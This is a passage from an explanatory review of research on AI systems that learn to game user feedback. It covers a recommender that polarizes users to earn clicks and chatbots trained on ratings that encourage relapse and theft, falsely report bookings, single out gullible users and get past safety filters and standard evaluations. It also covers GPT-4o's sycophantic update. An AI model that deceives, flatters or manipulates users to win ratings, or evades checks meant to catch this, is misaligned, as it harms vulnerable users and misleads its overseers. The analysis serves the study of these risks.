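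In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, seeing a post from the opposing side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more partisan. Each such post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't rise above 75 percent. The idea comes from studies in which seeing a lot of opposing content often made social media users more polarized. The model is much simpler, since even a single post has an effect.

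This rule can reward showing people posts they don't want. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth. Seven right-wing posts raise that chance from 40 percent to its limit of 75 percent. Those seven posts earn about 0.7 clicks, and the 23 left-wing posts that follow earn about 17, for a total of about 18. Showing 30 left-wing posts instead earns only 12.

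Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, then tested it in 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of an episode showing left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts to users who had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

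The centrist serves as a control because the polarizing rule doesn't apply to them. The recommender mostly showed this user what they already liked. The recommender followed the same three phases with four new users it hadn't encountered in training, such as one who clicks on half of left-wing posts and 5 percent of the others. The polarizing rule also applied to these users, so the test shows that the recommender could recognize an unfamiliar partisan from a few clicks, but not that the strategy would work on people who react differently.

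Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the second and third links hold by construction and only the first is a finding. The reinforcement learning system learned to give up clicks for several steps to gain more later, and it did so again each time they retrained it. However, conditions were close to ideal. They chose a basic form of Q-learning guaranteed to reach the best policy eventually, because the deep version that companies use might have settled on a good policy that did not tamper with users.

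A much simpler recommender earned similar reward. It chose posts at random for the first third of the episode, then kept showing whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, since training settled on polarizing users even though a safer policy was nearly as good. It could also be reassuring, because a company would lose little by ruling out polarization. But the comparison can't establish how much reward polarization added, because the simple recommender also polarizes users by accident. About three of its first ten posts come from the opposing side. A fairer comparison would be a recommender trained in the same simulation with the polarizing effect switched off, as their own definition of "exploiting" user tampering also requires.

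### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that learn from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.

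They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples of good and bad replies and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four kinds of situation.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned | What happens to the user before the last rating |
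|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as start drinking again | To encourage it | Nothing beyond reading the reply |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Nothing beyond reading the reply |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it | May believe something false |
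| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks | May act on the advice |

The original model behaved well in nearly all these situations, with some lapses in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Gemma-2 models also learned harmful behaviour, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

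The therapy-talk and political-questions simulations test only the first link, whether a chatbot learns to please users as they already are. The users want encouragement or agreement before the conversation starts, the chatbot learns to supply it, and the conversation ends after one reply.

In booking-assistance, the chatbot deceives the user without changing their standards. The user rates it higher because of a false belief, but they still want a ticket and would be angry to learn that they don't have one. The chatbot has corrupted the information the user bases the rating on, much as Everitt and colleagues' self-driving car does when it exploits a faulty GPS signal.

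Only action-advice contains the whole chain. A language model estimates how likely the user is to follow the advice, and the simulation then draws at random whether they do. A user who follows it has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to make users much more likely to follow the advice. But the good experience is part of the simulation's design, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The chatbot also changes the user's action and mood rather than any lasting preference. Retraining without the good experience would show how much of the chatbot's behaviour depends on it.

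Williams and colleagues call these results "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", a term they would reserve for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, which would allow more time to influence a user. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two steps. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the slow forms of influence that the theory associates with long horizons.

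### When only one user in fifty can be gamed

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who reward harmful encouragement, and the rest, who reward sound advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, like the notes a product with a memory feature might keep. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

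Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An invented example shows why so few are enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. The average ratings are then:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
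| Give everyone sound advice | 7.94 |
| Encourage only the gameable users | 8.02 |

A chatbot does best by advising everyone well unless it can tell the groups apart, in which case it gains by treating them differently, no matter how rare the gameable users are. The gain is only 0.08 points, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice it.

The chatbot can learn to identify gameable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles. The chatbot learned to treat people who liked red as gameable, and learned it faster than in the original setup. In another test, the chatbot started with identical information about both groups, so it could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with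 gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

Such targeting isn't user tampering, because the gameable users would have rewarded bad advice from the start and the chatbot only had to find them. But it could make tampering harder to detect if it ever occurred.

### Why the safeguards worked poorly

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

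They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including one that gave the filter a written list of principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the conversations that passed the filter were only borderline harmful, yet the chatbot trained on them still learned to behave harmfully much of the time.

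In the booking-assistance task, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all. Many of these conversations passed the filter, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. A user will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never realize that the chatbot discouraged a trip because it couldn't make the booking.

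Standard tests detected little of this harmful behaviour. Training on gameable users often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the behaviour.

The chatbot's written reasoning is also a poor guide to its incentives. Williams and colleagues trained it without written reasoning, then asked it to explain its goals before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it also wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. This apparent plan to make him dependent would have brought no reward in training, where every therapy-talk conversation ended after one reply.

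### Biased users and newer experiments

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* whether learning from such users makes a model dishonest in unrelated situations. They wrote 50 therapy scenarios, such as an office worker tempted to start binge drinking again, and generated about 20,000 opening messages from them. GPT-4o-mini played both "benign" users and "biased" ones, who favour answers that support their harmful inclinations. The simulated users rated each reply, and conversations normally lasted two exchanges.

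Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either with ordinary fine-tuning on the 10,000 best-rated conversations or with KTO on the best and worst 10,000. They then tested the models on DeceptionBench, which uses about 180 questions to check whether a model's answers contradict its own beliefs and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers, which was 26.9 before training.

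| Share of biased users | Fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 10% | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| 100% | 36.5 | 32.2 |

Hu and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that a model becomes noticeably more deceptive once 10 percent of users are biased. The rate of deception is about three percentage points higher than after training on benign users alone, a difference of five or six answers that could easily be chance. With fine-tuning, the rate falls again when 20 percent of users are biased. The results for benign users are identical for both training methods on every part of the test, which would be surprising for two separately trained models. The increase of nearly nine points with fine-tuning when all users are biased is more convincing.

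This experiment also tests only the first link. The biased users have fixed tastes, and the test questions don't involve those users. If the effect is real, it is a side effect of learning to please such users, and the developer could detect it in tasks that no user rates.

Training over several turns with simulated users has become common since then. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several such methods, including some that train tool-using agents and some that reward a model for asking useful questions. Its own simulated users sometimes leave out information that the agent needs. Agents trained with these users served them no better than agents trained with users who explained themselves fully. An assistant must deal with both users who say too little and users whose standards change, but these are different problems.

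*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that continuously updates a model on feedback from a simulated user with harmless tastes. One version of the user is an encouraging learner who offers only praise and accepts refusals without complaint. The language model playing the user has fixed parameters. This setup is useful for studying how a model drifts when nobody asks it for anything harmful, but it rules out lasting change in the user.

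### Evidence from real people

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, partly because exposing people to such chatbots would be unethical. They point to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Wen and others in which human evaluators judged answers to factual and coding questions. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing the evaluators that wrong answers were right. As in booking-assistance, the models deceived fixed judges, but here the judges were people.

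Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to game than paid annotators, because a user's messages reveal what might work on that user.

They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases are a reason to investigate those platforms, but there are too few of them to show that the training caused the behaviour.

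*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and others that tests the second link directly. GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. An assistant can therefore change what people choose without losing their approval. But GPT-4o was instructed to pursue the hidden objective and didn't learn it from training on ratings, and there is no sign that people gave higher ratings because their choices had changed.

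Jiang and colleagues studied a similar arrangement without human customers. They told 15 models to promote whichever of two options the model would normally advise against, such as an airline voucher worth less than the refund. Fourteen complied to some extent, while the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the worse option in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that used the customer's situation as pressure was 10.4 percentage points higher when the customer mentioned financial strain than when the customer said money was no problem. Current models can therefore exploit what users disclose about themselves, but whether they learn to do so from ratings depends on how developers train them.

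### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a deployed assistant going wrong after training on user feedback is the 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

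One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Adding a signal can weaken the old one's influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 40 percent of the total and users' ratings 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.8.

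OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting results. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's offline evaluations didn't catch the problem, and its testers were told to check tone and style but not specifically sycophancy, though some still felt the model was slightly "off". A/B tests on a small number of users were positive, and OpenAI released the new version. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, so they partly repeated the training signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful.

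Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become fawning. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had withdrawn the update for free users overnight and would finish withdrawing it for paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

This is good evidence for the first link, since OpenAI can see its own reward signals and blames them in part. But several changes arrived at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update changed its users in ways that then raised its ratings. The update was available for only a few days, and its training must have used ratings that people had given to earlier versions. Those people evidently liked some flattery already. The complaints also suggest that many users judged the new model by their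 old standards.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like final reward, this should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with flattery they come to need.

### Whether deployed systems change their users

Deployed recommenders provide better evidence on the second link, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different versions. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching people to the algorithmic feed shifted some of their political opinions, which supports this link. However, the earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram detected no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

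The X experiment doesn't establish the third link. Engagement rose along with the change in opinions, but the algorithm may have chosen posts that people would have found more engaging even if their opinions hadn't changed. Researchers could test this by later giving both groups the same feed and checking whether those whose opinions had shifted engaged with it more.

Google's work on search advertising, described by Hohnhold and colleagues, comes closest to documenting all three links in a deployed product. The ads people saw changed their willingness to click on later ones, and Google considered this effect when choosing between versions. However, engineers discovered the effect and decided to use it, rather than a learning algorithm finding it on its own, and the change was limited to a narrow habit.

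A developer could also use Google's method to test an assistant. Long-term users of a new version and people who had used only the old one would both rate the new version's replies. Higher ratings from the long-term users would suggest that the assistant had changed them in a way that raised its reward, but those users might only have learned to ask better questions. To separate these explanations, both groups could also rate a fixed set of replies, including some that were flattering but wrong. If the long-term users rated the wrong replies higher than the other group did, their standards had probably slipped. The developer could then train one copy of the assistant on each group's ratings and see whether the copy trained on the long-term users' ratings did more of whatever those users had rated higher.
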